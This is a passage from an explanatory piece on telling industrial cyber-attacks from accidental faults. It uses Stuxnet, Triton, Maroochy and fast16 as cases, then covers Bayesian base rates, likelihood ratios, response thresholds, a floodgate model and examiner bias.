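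During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's own program, which normally copied the current speed into the memory that any monitoring screen would read. The last value stayed there, and because the speed is supposed to be constant, a frozen number looked right. According to Albright and colleagues, the code also shut off the converters' own warnings. Many accounts say that Stuxnet also replayed recorded readings during this attack, but Langner says this is wrong and that the replay would not have worked on the smaller controllers.

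### How Stuxnet came to light

In January 2010, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites, noticed that centrifuges at Natanz were failing at an unprecedented rate. They could not tell why, and apparently neither could the Iranian technicians, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from the journalist Zetter's 2014 book. The inspectors counted the replacements on footage from cameras outside the cascade rooms, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet*.

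The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, so the makers of the newer version first infected Iranian engineering companies whose staff might carry it in on USB flash drives. In July 2009 an engineer at one of these companies posted on a Siemens user forum that all the company's computers had the same error in a file belonging to Siemens' programming software. He had noticed that a clean computer worked normally if he copied files to it from a disc, but developed the error if he copied the same files from a flash drive. He correctly suspected a virus that spread by flash drive, but he and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. Nothing in the forum discussion suggests that they solved the problem.

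Signature-based virus scanners look for malware that somebody has already identified. Langner reports that in 2007 an unknown person submitted an early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many scanners. Nobody recognised it as malware for another six years. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence against custom-built malware.

In June 2010, clients in Iran asked VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian anti-virus company, about computers that kept crashing and restarting. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *How much do you know about Stuxnet?* (2024), people first took the crashes for a Windows bug caused by a conflict between installed programs. Then researchers found a handful of malicious files on one of the computers. *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) credits Sergey Ulasen, who led the team that developed VirusBlokAda's anti-virus engine, with discovering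 Stuxnet.

Those files ruled out a fault as the cause of the computer crashes, but not yet of the centrifuge problems. To do that, analysts had to decipher the code and compare its numbers with the plant's equipment. One sequence returned the motors to 1,064 revolutions per second. A government official had told Albright and colleagues in 2008 that this was the nominal speed of the IR-1 centrifuge, and an official close to the IAEA gave 1,065. The highest speed in the code was also very close to the most that an IR-1 rotor can withstand. A programmer targeting some other machine would have been unlikely to choose both numbers.

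### How many failures were too many

Inspectors who knew the normal failure rate could have known that this one was unusual without seeing any code. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. At 10% a year, Iran should have expected about 869 failures over twelve months, or 72 a month. Estimates of how many it replaced within a few months range from 1,000 to 2,000.

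The excess depends heavily on how long "a few months" was:

| Assumed period | Expected failures | Excess if Iran replaced 1,000 | Excess if Iran replaced 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72 | 928 (14 times the expected number) | 1,928 (28 times) |
| 3 months | 217 | 783 (4.6 times) | 1,783 (9.2 times) |
| 6 months | 435 | 565 (2.3 times) | 1,565 (4.6 times) |
| 12 months | 869 | 131 (1.2 times) | 1,131 (2.3 times) |

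Even the lower estimate is far above normal if the centrifuges broke within three months, but it would hardly stand out over a year. The IAEA's reports support a short period. In module A26, the plant's second large hall section, at least 11 of the 18 cascades developed a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010. But staff may not have replaced the centrifuges as soon as they broke. The number of cascades enriching uranium in A26 had already fallen from 12 in June to 6 in November. If centrifuges began breaking in June and staff removed most of the broken ones in January, the lower estimate is only twice the number expected over those roughly seven months.

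The result also depends on which centrifuges one counts. Module A26 held 2,952, so about 74 would normally have failed there in three months. If most of the 1,000 came from A26, failures in that module were more than ten times the normal rate, which the plant-wide average partly obscures. The upper estimate is harder to support. The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, but Albright and colleagues infer only about 1,000 replacements, and a disconnected centrifuge is not necessarily broken.

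Production of enriched uranium rose significantly in the same three months, so anyone who watched only the plant's output would have thought the plant was improving.

The normal breakage rate may itself include damage from the attack. Albright and colleagues cite their 2008 interview as evidence that the centrifuges broke unusually often even without the malware. They wrote this before anyone knew of the malware's earlier version. If that version was active by late 2007, some of the breakage that officials regarded as normal may have been sabotage. Langner believes that Iran's trouble with this type of centrifuge goes back to 1987, so the malware cannot account for all of it. But an engineer who calculates the normal rate from a period when an attacker was already present will set the threshold for suspicion too high.

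### The damage remains an inference

A failure rate several times the normal one is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not prove an attack, because a bad batch of parts can also make hundreds of machines fail together. Albright and colleagues considered whether the centrifuges in A26 were poorly made. They thought this possible but unusual, because the module built before A26 ran relatively well, and poor manufacturing would not explain why the A26 centrifuges took so long to fail. They also considered whether the older module contained better centrifuges from a foreign supplier, and A26 was the first module Iran built from its own parts. They found no evidence of the secret delivery of up to 2,500 machines that this would have required.

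They called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the apparent damage but said that questions remained. The newer version of Stuxnet checked for enough frequency converters from two particular manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, before attacking, and they could not confirm that the plant used converters from either one. They also did not know whether separate safety systems would have protected the centrifuges during an attack.

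Langner is equally cautious about the outcome. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and he writes that the problems in the IAEA's 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause. His analysis of the code shows what the attackers wanted to achieve and how, but not how many rotors they broke. Zetter goes further in her book and says the changes at the plant "mapped precisely" to what Stuxnet's makers designed it to do. By her figures, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984 between June and November 2009. But a centrifuge can stop enriching without breaking, and she too leaves open how much of the drop came from each version of Stuxnet.

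The evidence for damage from the pressure attack is weaker still. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that a single attack could destroy all 54 centrifuges whose valves stayed open, a third of the cascade. If the centrifuges at the point where gas enters survived, the loss would be up to 30, or about 18% of the cascade. The Institute also learned that up to 20% of the plant's centrifuges had crashed in the plant's early period. The code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, so one attack could have destroyed about 6% of a module in the milder case and 11% in the worse one. Reaching 20% would have taken several attacks or other causes as well. The Institute notes that incompetent operation could have produced the same failure rate.

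Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the damage. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad said that attackers had used software to create problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. Six days earlier, the head of the country's atomic energy organisation had said that staff had found the virus and prevented any harm. Both had reasons to play down the damage, but Ahmadinejad's admission is some evidence of it because it was embarrassing. It is therefore well established that someone attacked the plant, and probable that the attack broke centrifuges, but the number broken is uncertain.

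### Two shorter misdiagnoses

In 2017, the Triton malware attacked a different kind of controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted safety controllers, which are separate computers that stop a process when a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In June, one of these systems shut down part of the plant, and the people who examined it reportedly blamed a mechanical fault. That was a natural conclusion, since a safety system is supposed to stop the plant when equipment fails. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

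In August several safety controllers shut the plant down again. Each had redundant processors running the same program, and this time investigators learned that a check had found a mismatch between the processors' copies. A hardware defect could also cause a mismatch, but investigators ruled out an ordinary fault after finding a program on an engineer's workstation that was disguised as a tool for reading the controllers' logs and could load new code into them. The attackers seem to have triggered the shutdowns by mistake while trying to gain control of the safety system. A US indictment made public in 2022 attributes both shutdowns to the malware.

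In early 2000, an attacker disrupted the council's sewage system in Maroochy Shire, on the coast of Queensland, Australia, without using malware. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost radio contact with it. A contractor had only recently installed the radio control system, so early faults in it were an obvious explanation. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel.

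An engineer from the contractor began recording the radio messages and found that the disruptive ones carried the identification number of pumping station 14. He went to the station, found it working properly and gave it a new number. Messages marked 14 still arrived, so they had to be coming from somewhere else and not from a defect at the station. In April 2000 police stopped the car of Vitek Boden, a former supervisor at the contractor, and found a radio and a control computer inside. A court later sent him to prison for two years.

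At Maroochy, the engineer ruled out a fault by changing one thing and predicting how a real fault would then behave. The investigators at the Saudi plant had to wait for the attackers to make a second mistake, and at Natanz the evidence came from computers outside the plant. Only the Maroochy engineer's method can be used by other investigators without relying on luck.

### Sabotage that looked like a calculation error

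In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16, malware whose oldest parts date from around 2005. The malware altered calculations rather than machinery. Symantec's *Fast16*, a technical analysis from May 2026, confirms that the targets included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. When an infected computer loaded one of these programs, fast16 changed a few of the program's instructions in memory so that it calculated false pressures, but only in certain simulations of explosives. Symantec concludes that the attackers almost certainly wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

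The operators at Natanz saw normal readings while their machines were under attack. Users of the programs fast16 targeted would have seen bad results from designs that might have been sound, and would have had good reason to look for a mistake in their own work. Vikram Thakur of Symantec notes in Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) that people in 2005 still considered computers mostly trustworthy.

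Symantec suggests that the users went back to an older version of the simulation software when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. The malware contained separate instructions for up to ten versions, and its makers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. If Symantec is right, the rollback would have worked at first and wrongly suggested a bug in the newer version. This assumes that the attackers wrote the instructions in that order, and nobody knows how the users reacted. Symantec adds that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the malware changed single values without changing others that depend on them.

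Repeating a calculation on a second computer can expose such an error, but that computer has to be outside the affected network and run software from a separate source. SentinelOne's researchers, quoted in Security Affairs' *Fast16*, say that checking the results on a separate system would defeat this kind of sabotage. But the malware spread to other computers on the same network, so another computer there could have given the same false answer.

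### A measurement the controller cannot change

These cases support checks that a plant can make before it has any sign of malware. The most direct is to measure the process with an instrument that bypasses the suspect controller, such as the water-level scale at a floodgate. At Natanz, a separate speed sensor with its own recorder would have shown the rotors speeding up while the controller's reported speed stayed the same. Langner thinks experienced staff could even have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets.

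A quick look would probably have missed the two speed attacks, which together lasted 65 minutes and recurred about every 54 days. A check at a random moment had roughly one chance in 1,200 of falling within one. The separate instrument must therefore record continuously. It must also be independent all the way to the sensor, because if Langner is right about the altered calibration, a second screen connected to the same pressure controllers would have shown the same false pressures.

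If the two readings disagree, the cause may still be a fault, since a program can freeze by accident and leave an old number in memory. A fault is a harder explanation to support when a stretch of readings repeats exactly every 21 seconds. Real pressures fluctuate slightly, so an exact repeat suggests that someone recorded the readings and replayed them. Checking for repeats would not have helped against the speed attack, where a constant value was normal.

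The check would also have missed Triton if the attackers had managed to change only the safety controllers. The plant would have run normally, with correct pressures and temperatures on every instrument, but the safety system would have failed when it was needed.

### A trusted copy of the code

Comparing a controller's code with a trusted copy, as NIST recommends, can reveal an attack before it affects the process. At Natanz, this comparison should have exposed the malicious code that Stuxnet added at the start of the smaller controllers' main program. But Stuxnet also replaced part of the software that engineers' computers used to communicate with the controllers, and it hid the added code from anyone using an infected computer. Responders therefore have to read the controller's code from a computer that has never been connected to the suspect system.

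The trusted copy may be the source of the infection. Stuxnet's early version infected a computer when someone opened what looked like an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers. According to Langner, the file's only odd feature was that it lacked a copyright notice and licence terms. A plant that had kept such a file as its trusted copy would have compared one infected copy with another.

A comparison can also miss an attack because it checks the wrong thing. At Natanz, checking the main controller's program would not have shown engineers how the small pressure controllers were calibrated, so they would have needed a record of those settings too. Triton's makers put code into the safety controllers' working memory, where a comparison of stored programs would not find it and a restart would erase it. With fast16, the simulation program on the disk was unchanged, so if an investigator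 had removed the disk and computed the program's hash on a clean machine, it would have matched the manufacturer's. At Maroochy, the attacker could send valid commands by radio without changing a station's program.

### Failures compared with history

Engineers need only good maintenance records to compare current failure rates with past ones. At Natanz, this comparison would have shown that the winter of 2009 to 2010 was unusual, especially if engineers had counted failures by module and by when machines broke instead of when they were replaced. But an attacker who breaks only a few more machines than usual can keep the failure rate within its normal range, as the pressure attack may have done. The comparison would not have helped at Maroochy, where the control system was too new to have a useful history, or at the Saudi plant in June 2017, where engineers had only one shutdown and so no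 rate to compare.

When the rate does rise, engineers can test the rival explanations by swapping parts. They can put centrifuges from the suspect batch in a cascade with a different controller, and fit centrifuges from a good batch where the failures occurred. If the breakages follow the batch, the parts are probably bad. If the replacements keep breaking in the same place, the cause is something that stayed there, such as the pipes, the power supply or the controller. At Natanz the test would have been slow, because the speed attacks came about a month apart and a centrifuge could have run well in between. It would have failed if the other controller carried the same malware.

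## Weighing the evidence with probabilities

An unknown account or a jump in the failure rate makes an attack more likely, but an attack may still be improbable. If attacks are rare enough, most unknown accounts have an innocent explanation. To judge how much a finding should change their minds, responders need the base rate, which is the share of comparable incidents that turn out to be attacks. They also need the finding's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is in an attack than in an accident.

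### How common attacks are

Telecom operators in the European Union must report serious incidents to their national regulators whatever the cause, so their reports are a good source of base rates for outages. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025) counted 188 incidents in 2024 in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, a report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Cause | 2024 | 2012 to 2024 |
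|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 (60%) | 1,245 (65%) |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 376 (20%) |
| Natural phenomenon | 25 (13%) | 186 (10%) |
| Malicious act | 15 (8%) | 114 (6%) |

Many of the malicious acts did not involve hacking. Of the 15 in 2024, seven involved cable cuts, three involved arson and three involved cable theft. Over the thirteen years, nearly half of the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, and only 2% involved exploiting a software flaw. An engineer estimating how likely it is that hackers caused a server crash should therefore start well below 8%.

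The pattern for data breaches is almost the reverse. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and classes only 8% of them as "miscellaneous errors". Intrusions into systems make up 61%, tricks played on staff 17% and simple attacks on web applications 10%. Verizon also found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but that figure includes breaches in which attackers deceived people, so it is not an error rate.

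ENISA and Verizon count different events. Of ENISA's 188 incidents, 178 were service outages. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data has definitely reached someone with no right to it. A failed disk or a severed cable stops a service without disclosing data, so Verizon doesn't count such accidents as breaches. An accidental breach is more often something like a misdelivery, which *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists among the most common errors in hospitals.

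The sources also get their cases from different people. Verizon's contributors include police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Organisations mostly call them when they suspect a crime or expect a claim, so an accident that the IT department has already explained is less likely to reach them. This makes it hard to infer a trend from the figures. Errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, but their share would also fall if contributors supplied more attacks.

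A base rate is most useful when it comes from incidents like the one at hand. In manufacturing, three kinds of attack account for 91% of the breaches in Verizon's data, while in health care errors are still among the three largest categories. In the telecom data, 65 of the 188 incidents began with a failure at another company, and only two of those 65 were malicious. An operator whose supplier has just failed could reasonably start from a 3% chance of malice. But narrowing the comparison leaves fewer cases, and one more attack would have raised that figure to almost 5%.

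#### Missed attacks in the records

These figures include only the attacks that somebody recognised. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams to Distinguish between Intentional Attacks*, write that operators of industrial control systems often mistake an attack for a technical failure at first. They suggest this may be because failures are much more common, or because staff believe nobody would target their plant.

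Staff who expect a fault because their records contain few attacks may record the next attack as a fault too, and the records will then seem to justify the expectation. If telecom investigators missed one attack in 2024 for every one of the 15 they recorded, the true number was 30 out of 188 incidents, or 16%. Mistaking accidents for attacks would instead inflate the count, and just five such mistakes would make up a third of the recorded attacks. Nobody knows how large either error is, so responders do better to try several base rates than to rely on one.

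### How far a finding should shift the odds

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 5% means one attack for every 19 accidents, or odds of 1 to 19. Responders multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of each finding:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

In the telecom figures, seven of the 15 malicious incidents (47%) involved a cut cable, as did 34 of the other 173 (20%). A cut cable was therefore about 2.4 times as common in attacks as in accidents. Multiplying the starting odds of an attack, 15 to 173, by 2.4 gives about 7 to 34, or a 17% probability that a cable cut was malicious. Counting directly gives the same answer, since seven of the 41 cable cuts were malicious.

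This ratio is less reliable than it looks. According to Naydenov and colleagues, operators reported no malicious cable cuts in 2023. The same calculation with the 2023 figures would have given a likelihood ratio of zero, and anyone who took it literally would have ruled out sabotage for every cable cut the next year, when seven cases occurred.

#### An invented example

Most findings have no statistics behind them, so responders have to estimate the likelihood ratio. Suppose the pumps at a water plant stop, and 5% of such stoppages are attacks, which makes the starting odds of an attack 1 to 19. Responders find an unfamiliar account on the control computer, which they consider six times as probable in an attack as in an accident. They also find that somebody signed in from outside the plant the night before, which they consider four times as probable in an attack. If the findings are independent,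 the odds become 24 to 19 (1 × 6 × 4 to 19), and the probability of an attack rises from 5% to about 56%.

"Independent" here means that the outside sign-in is equally common in attacks with and without an unfamiliar account, and that the same is true of accidents. This is doubtful at a plant that gives temporary accounts to contractors who work remotely. Once such an account exists, an outside sign-in is expected, so finding one adds little evidence.

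The table covers 2,000 hypothetical stoppages. In the dependent case, 60% of the incidents with an unfamiliar account also have an outside sign-in, and this rate is the same for attacks and accidents.

| Incidents | Attacks | Accidents | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stoppages | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| With an unfamiliar account | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| With both findings, if independent | 24 | 19 | 56% |
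| With both findings, if dependent | 36 | 114 | 24% |

In the dependent case, the outside sign-in adds nothing, although on its own it would be four times as probable in an attack as in an accident. Responders should therefore ask how much more probable each new finding is in an attack, given everything they have already found. Dependence can also make a pair of findings stronger evidence than multiplying their separate ratios would suggest. This happens when the two almost never occur together by accident but one kind of attack always produces both.

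The base rate matters as much as the findings do:

| Base rate | Probability of attack, findings independent | Probability of attack, findings dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 56% | 24% |
| 8% | 68% | 34% |
| 16% | 82% | 53% |

Finding nothing also has a likelihood ratio. In the hypothetical plant, 40% of attacks and 90% of accidents show no unfamiliar account, so finding none has a ratio of 0.44 and lowers the probability of an attack from 5% to 2.3%. If the computer kept no list of accounts, the search would find nothing in every case and the probability would stay at 5%.

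### When to respond as to an attack

Responders have to act on an uncertain probability, because carrying on as usual is also a decision. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, and let each *C* be the extra harm that a wrong response does compared with the right one. If responders treat the incident as an attack, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm). If they treat it as an accident, the expected cost is *p* × *C*(missed attack). The attack response is cheaper on average when

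*p* × *C*(missed attack) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm)

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(missed attack))

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If both are equally bad, it is 50%. At a floodgate in high water, taking the controls out of service might cause a flood, so a false alarm could be four times as bad as a missed attack, and the threshold would be 80%.

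With a threshold of 10%, the responders at the invented plant should act as soon as they find the unfamiliar account, because the probability of an attack is already 24%. They do not need to determine whether the outside sign-in is independent evidence. They would need to if the base rate were 1%, because the two findings together would give a probability of 20% if they are independent but only 6%, which is below the threshold, if they are not.

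The probability of an attack can cross the threshold while an accident remains more likely. At 24%, an accident is still about three times as likely, so a team that responds as if there were an attack will usually find that there wasn't one. Managers who judge the team only by its false alarms would teach it to set the threshold too high.

A team also rarely has to choose a single response. Copying a machine's memory before a restart wastes little time if the cause turns out to be an accident, so it is worth doing even when an attack is very improbable. Shutting down the plant is very disruptive, so it needs a much higher probability. Because each measure has its own threshold, responders can start with the least disruptive and move on to the others as evidence of an attack comes in.

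The rule also helps responders decide whether to wait for another test. A test is worth a delay only if some possible result would change the decision. With the probability of an attack at 56% and the threshold at 10%, the responders would go back to treating the incident as an accident only after a result at least 11 times as probable in an accident as in an attack. If the next test can't produce evidence that strong, they shouldn't delay the response for it.

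The weak point is the factor of nine between the costs, which is judged rather than measured. Errors in it change the threshold only moderately, to 17% with a factor of five or about 5% with a factor of 20. The rule also minimises the average cost over many incidents, which is of little help to a plant that could not survive one flood. For such a plant, the cost of a missed attack should include closure.

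### The floodgate model

Chockalingam and colleagues built their 2021 model for one problem, in which a water-level sensor at a Dutch floodgate reports the wrong level. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which a program recalculates every probability when the operator enters a finding. Contributing factors, such as easy physical access to the sensor, are at the top. They set the probability of an attack before anyone has run a test, as a base rate does. The cause, either an attack or a technical failure, is in the middle. Test results are at the bottom and work like the findings at the invented plant.

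Chockalingam and colleagues identified 14 factors through a workshop with five specialists and questionnaires from nine others. Each factor is either present or absent, which makes 16,384 combinations, and a complete model needs a probability of attack for each one. By grouping related factors, they reduced the 14 to eight and the combinations to 256. For example, they combined exposure to severe weather, marine growth and passing ships into a single factor for a sensor in an exposed place.

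Even 256 probabilities are too many to ask of anyone. They therefore used a formula, called the DeMorgan model, that needs only nine:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − *v*₀)(1 − *v*₁) … (1 − *v*₅)] × (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃)

Each value from *v*₁ to *v*₅ belongs to a factor that makes an attack more probable: easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, a lack of updates for that software, and a lack of checks on the sensor's data. Each *d* belongs to a factor that points to a failure: poor maintenance, an exposed location, or a lack of shielding against electromagnetic interference. The formula leaves out any absent factor. The remaining value, *v*₀, allows for routes of attack that nobody thought to include.

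Ten experts on the Dutch water sector supplied the probabilities, five in a second workshop and five by questionnaire. They answered separately to avoid influencing each other, and Chockalingam and colleagues averaged the answers with equal weight. An average can hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the average is about 10%, which none of them believes. The experts in this study seem to have agreed fairly well, at least on most of the five variables for which the paper shows the spread of answers.

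With all five attack factors present and no failure factor, the model gives a 97% probability that an attack caused the wrong reading. Poor maintenance or an exposed location alone lowers this to 24%, and missing shielding alone lowers it to 38%. The formula multiplies the probability by about 0.25 for each of the first two factors and 0.39 for the third, so all three together lower it to 0.97 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.39, or about 2%.

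The 97% is hard to believe. The attack factors describe how easily someone could tamper with the sensor, not whether anyone has tried, and a sensor that is easy to reach can still break. Dutch specialists also reported few or no cyber-attacks on their water infrastructure, so the experts had almost no experience to check the figure against. At a plant where attacks are rare, an exposed but well-maintained sensor that gives a wrong reading probably has an ordinary fault.

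A different weakness is that the model treats test results as independent of one another once the cause is known. Chockalingam and colleagues include nine results, among them suspicious traffic in the plant's network, abnormalities in other components, a deteriorated cable, and correct readings after someone cleans or recalibrates the sensor. A faulty network switch could produce both the suspicious traffic and the abnormalities in other components. The model would count these as two separate signs and overstate the probability of an attack, in the same way as the responders who multiplied six by four. It also counts a wrong reading from a second sensor towards an attack, which would have misled investigators at Taum Sauk.

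#### Two invented scenarios and no real ones

Chockalingam and colleagues demonstrated the model on two scenarios of their own. In the first, unauthorised people cannot easily reach the sensor, maintenance is poor, the location is exposed, the cable has deteriorated, and cleaning the sensor restores correct readings. The model gives a technical failure the highest probability. In the second, the sensor is easy to reach, well maintained and in a sheltered place, and a second sensor also gives wrong readings. The model gives an attack the highest probability.

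Neither result was in much doubt. In the scenario with poor maintenance and an exposed location, the published probabilities gave an attack at most a 6% chance before any test, and both test results also pointed to a failure. An operator would need help when a badly maintained sensor is also easy to reach and its tests disagree, but none of the scenarios covers this case.

The floodgate was too critical to experiment on, so nobody tested the model on a real incident. Later work extended the method but didn't test it on real incidents either. Abbas, Chockalingam and colleagues (2021), in *A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures*, built software that can update the starting probabilities from a plant's own records, but left further evaluation to future work. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks to distinguish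 between intentional attacks*, explained how to obtain the probabilities from experts and again demonstrated the method on an example from water management. Because the model's percentages are averaged opinions and nobody knows how often its conclusions are right, it is most useful as a checklist of what to look for.

### Competing hypotheses

The floodgate model allows only two causes, an attack and a technical failure, so it divides all the probability between them even if an operator has mounted the sensor in the wrong place. Chockalingam and colleagues had included a third category for such cases in their 2019 design. It is easy to leave the true explanation out of any calculation of this kind, and more accurate numbers do not correct the omission.

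Analysis of competing hypotheses addresses that mistake and needs no numbers. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed it for intelligence analysts. The team first lists every plausible explanation, including unwelcome ones, and then every finding, including the absence of evidence they would have expected. The team then takes one finding at a time and marks whether it fits each explanation. This keeps people from only gathering support for the explanation they favour.

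In this invented case, two sensors at a floodgate both read too low:

| Finding | Both sensors wore out | A technician set both wrongly | Someone tampered with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors read too low | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Both are wrong by exactly 40 centimetres | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| The logs show no unknown sign-ins | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| After recalibration, both read correctly for a month | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

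The low readings fit every explanation, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 and they don't help to choose between the explanations. An investigator who wanted to prove tampering could collect many such findings and feel more certain with each. To avoid this, Heuer's method ranks explanations by the evidence against them. In this case, no evidence counts against the explanation that the technician made a mistake.

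The team then checks how much the ranking depends on one or two findings that could be wrong or deceptive. Both marks against tampering are weak, because an intruder could have erased the sign-ins and stopped interfering once staff began to look. Two marks against wear are stronger, because worn sensors seldom err by exactly the same amount and usually drift again after recalibration. Counting the marks would hide this difference.

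The method also ignores base rates, so it can rank a far-fetched explanation that no evidence contradicts above a common one that a single piece of evidence contradicts. It produces a ranking rather than probabilities, so responders cannot compare the result with a threshold of 10%. They can use the table to check that they have considered every explanation, then assign rough probabilities to the two or three that remain.

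### What examiners know before they look

Both methods take the findings as given, but people produce those findings, and their existing beliefs can affect what they notice. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, studied this in 53 specialists from eight countries who examine computers for evidence. They compared what the examiners observed when they had different background information about a case.

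Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reported that the background information biased the examiners' observations and that consistency between examiners was low. Asking a second examiner who has the same background information will not reveal the bias, because it pushes both examiners in the same direction. A second examiner does help with inconsistency, which makes one examiner's report a poor guide to what another would have found.

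Background information can affect what an examiner notices as well as what they conclude. A colleague can correct a wrong conclusion by rereading the list of findings, but an overlooked trace won't be on that list. For example, a responder who has heard that a supplier released a faulty update may overlook an odd sign-in, and anyone who later calculates a probability will do so without that evidence.

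The examiners in the experiment worked on a criminal case, and the 53 participants, from eight countries, were not a random sample of the profession. Incident responders may be less prone to bias because they can often test a suspicion directly, for example by rolling back a change, or more prone because they work under time pressure and hear rumours on the incident call. The experiment can't show which is true, but its results make it unreasonable to assume that bias doesn't affect how people interpret technical evidence.

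Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias* lists two of the safeguards that Sunde and Dror recommend. Examiners should receive only the background information they need for the task, and laboratories should slip invented cases into the normal workload to measure examiners' performance. A response team can adopt the first safeguard by asking one person to list all sign-ins from the past week without telling them what the supplier has announced.

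Some withheld information is relevant. News that attackers have just hit similar companies, for example, raises the probability of an attack. But a team can count that news twice if it leads an examiner to describe an ambiguous account as malicious and the team leader then raises the base rate because of it. The leader should therefore apply the base rate, and the examiner should report only what is on the machine and how often it would appear in an attack and in an accident.

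### When the attacker imitates a fault

Weighing evidence this way assumes that attacks and accidents leave different evidence. An attacker who knows what a fault looks like can remove the difference, as the makers of Stuxnet did by feeding normal readings to the operators. The better the imitation, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1. If the imitation is perfect, the probability of an attack stays at the base rate. If that rate is 5% and the threshold for treating an incident as an attack is 10%, responders will treat every such attack as an accident.

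Evidence that seems to rule out an attack is even more misleading. Suppose that responders find no trace of an intruder, and that in past cases such a clean result was ten times as probable in an accident as in an attack. They would lower the probability from 5% to about 0.5%. But the past cases are those that somebody solved, and so they mostly involve attackers who left traces. If a share *q* of all attackers imitate a fault perfectly, the correct likelihood ratio is

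*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.1

If half of attackers imitate an accident perfectly (*q* = 0.5), the ratio is 0.55, and the probability falls only to 2.8%. More clean results hardly lower it further, because the combined ratio can't drop below *q*, which keeps the probability above about 2.6%. Nobody can measure *q* from incident records, because perfect imitations are recorded as accidents. These misrecorded attacks also make the base rate of attacks look too low.

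This limit matters only in some cases, because many attackers have no reason to imitate a fault. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, and a gang that wants a ransom has to make itself known. Imitation also takes considerable resources, as it did for the makers of Stuxnet. Responders at a plant that a government might want to sabotage should assume a much higher *q* than those at an ordinary office.

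An attacker also has to imitate the fault everywhere responders might look. The likelihood ratio stays high for readings from an instrument that bypasses the controllers, because a worn-out centrifuge does not make the controller and a separate sensor report different speeds. Tests that responders devise after the failure, such as renumbering the pumping station at Maroochy, are even better because the attacker cannot prepare for them.

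If no such test is available, the decision depends on the costs. When a missed attack costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold lies below the 5% base rate, and responders should treat the failure as a possible attack even though no evidence points to one. Few plants can afford to shut down after every fault, but reading a controller's code from a clean computer while the process runs costs far less, so a plant can investigate many ordinary faults to catch one attack.

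## From a hostile act to what was intended

Suppose engineers read a controller's code from a clean computer and find commands that none of them wrote. An accident is now a poor explanation, because somebody added the commands deliberately. But that person may have wanted to wreck the pumps, spy on the plant or prove that its protection was weak, and the same commands could serve all three purposes. Four questions lead from the act to the aim:

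1. Was the act deliberate?
2. Did someone with the right to authorise it do so?
3. Was the harm that followed the aim?
4. If not, did the person foresee it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If the act was a slip, investigators don't need to look for an aim, and if the plant's owner ordered it, a phone call may settle the matter. Whether someone wanted the harm and whether they foresaw it are separate questions, because people often accept harm they don't want. A thief who crashes a server while copying files may have known this could happen and carried on anyway. Investigators should also ask the questions separately for each harm.

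### Evidence about the aim

Six kinds of evidence are relevant to what the person intended, but each can also be explained without assuming that they meant to do this harm.

| Evidence | What it may suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | The attackers wanted to hurt this victim | Malware that spreads by itself arrived by chance |
| Effort spent | The result mattered a great deal to them | They used tools they already had |
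| Concealment | They knew that they were doing wrong | A tester hid to see whether staff would notice |
| Persistence after a block | They were determined to get in | A forgotten program kept retrying |
| Restraint | They limited the damage to avoid discovery | They never wanted to do damage |
| Who gained | Whoever gained ordered the act | Someone gained by luck |

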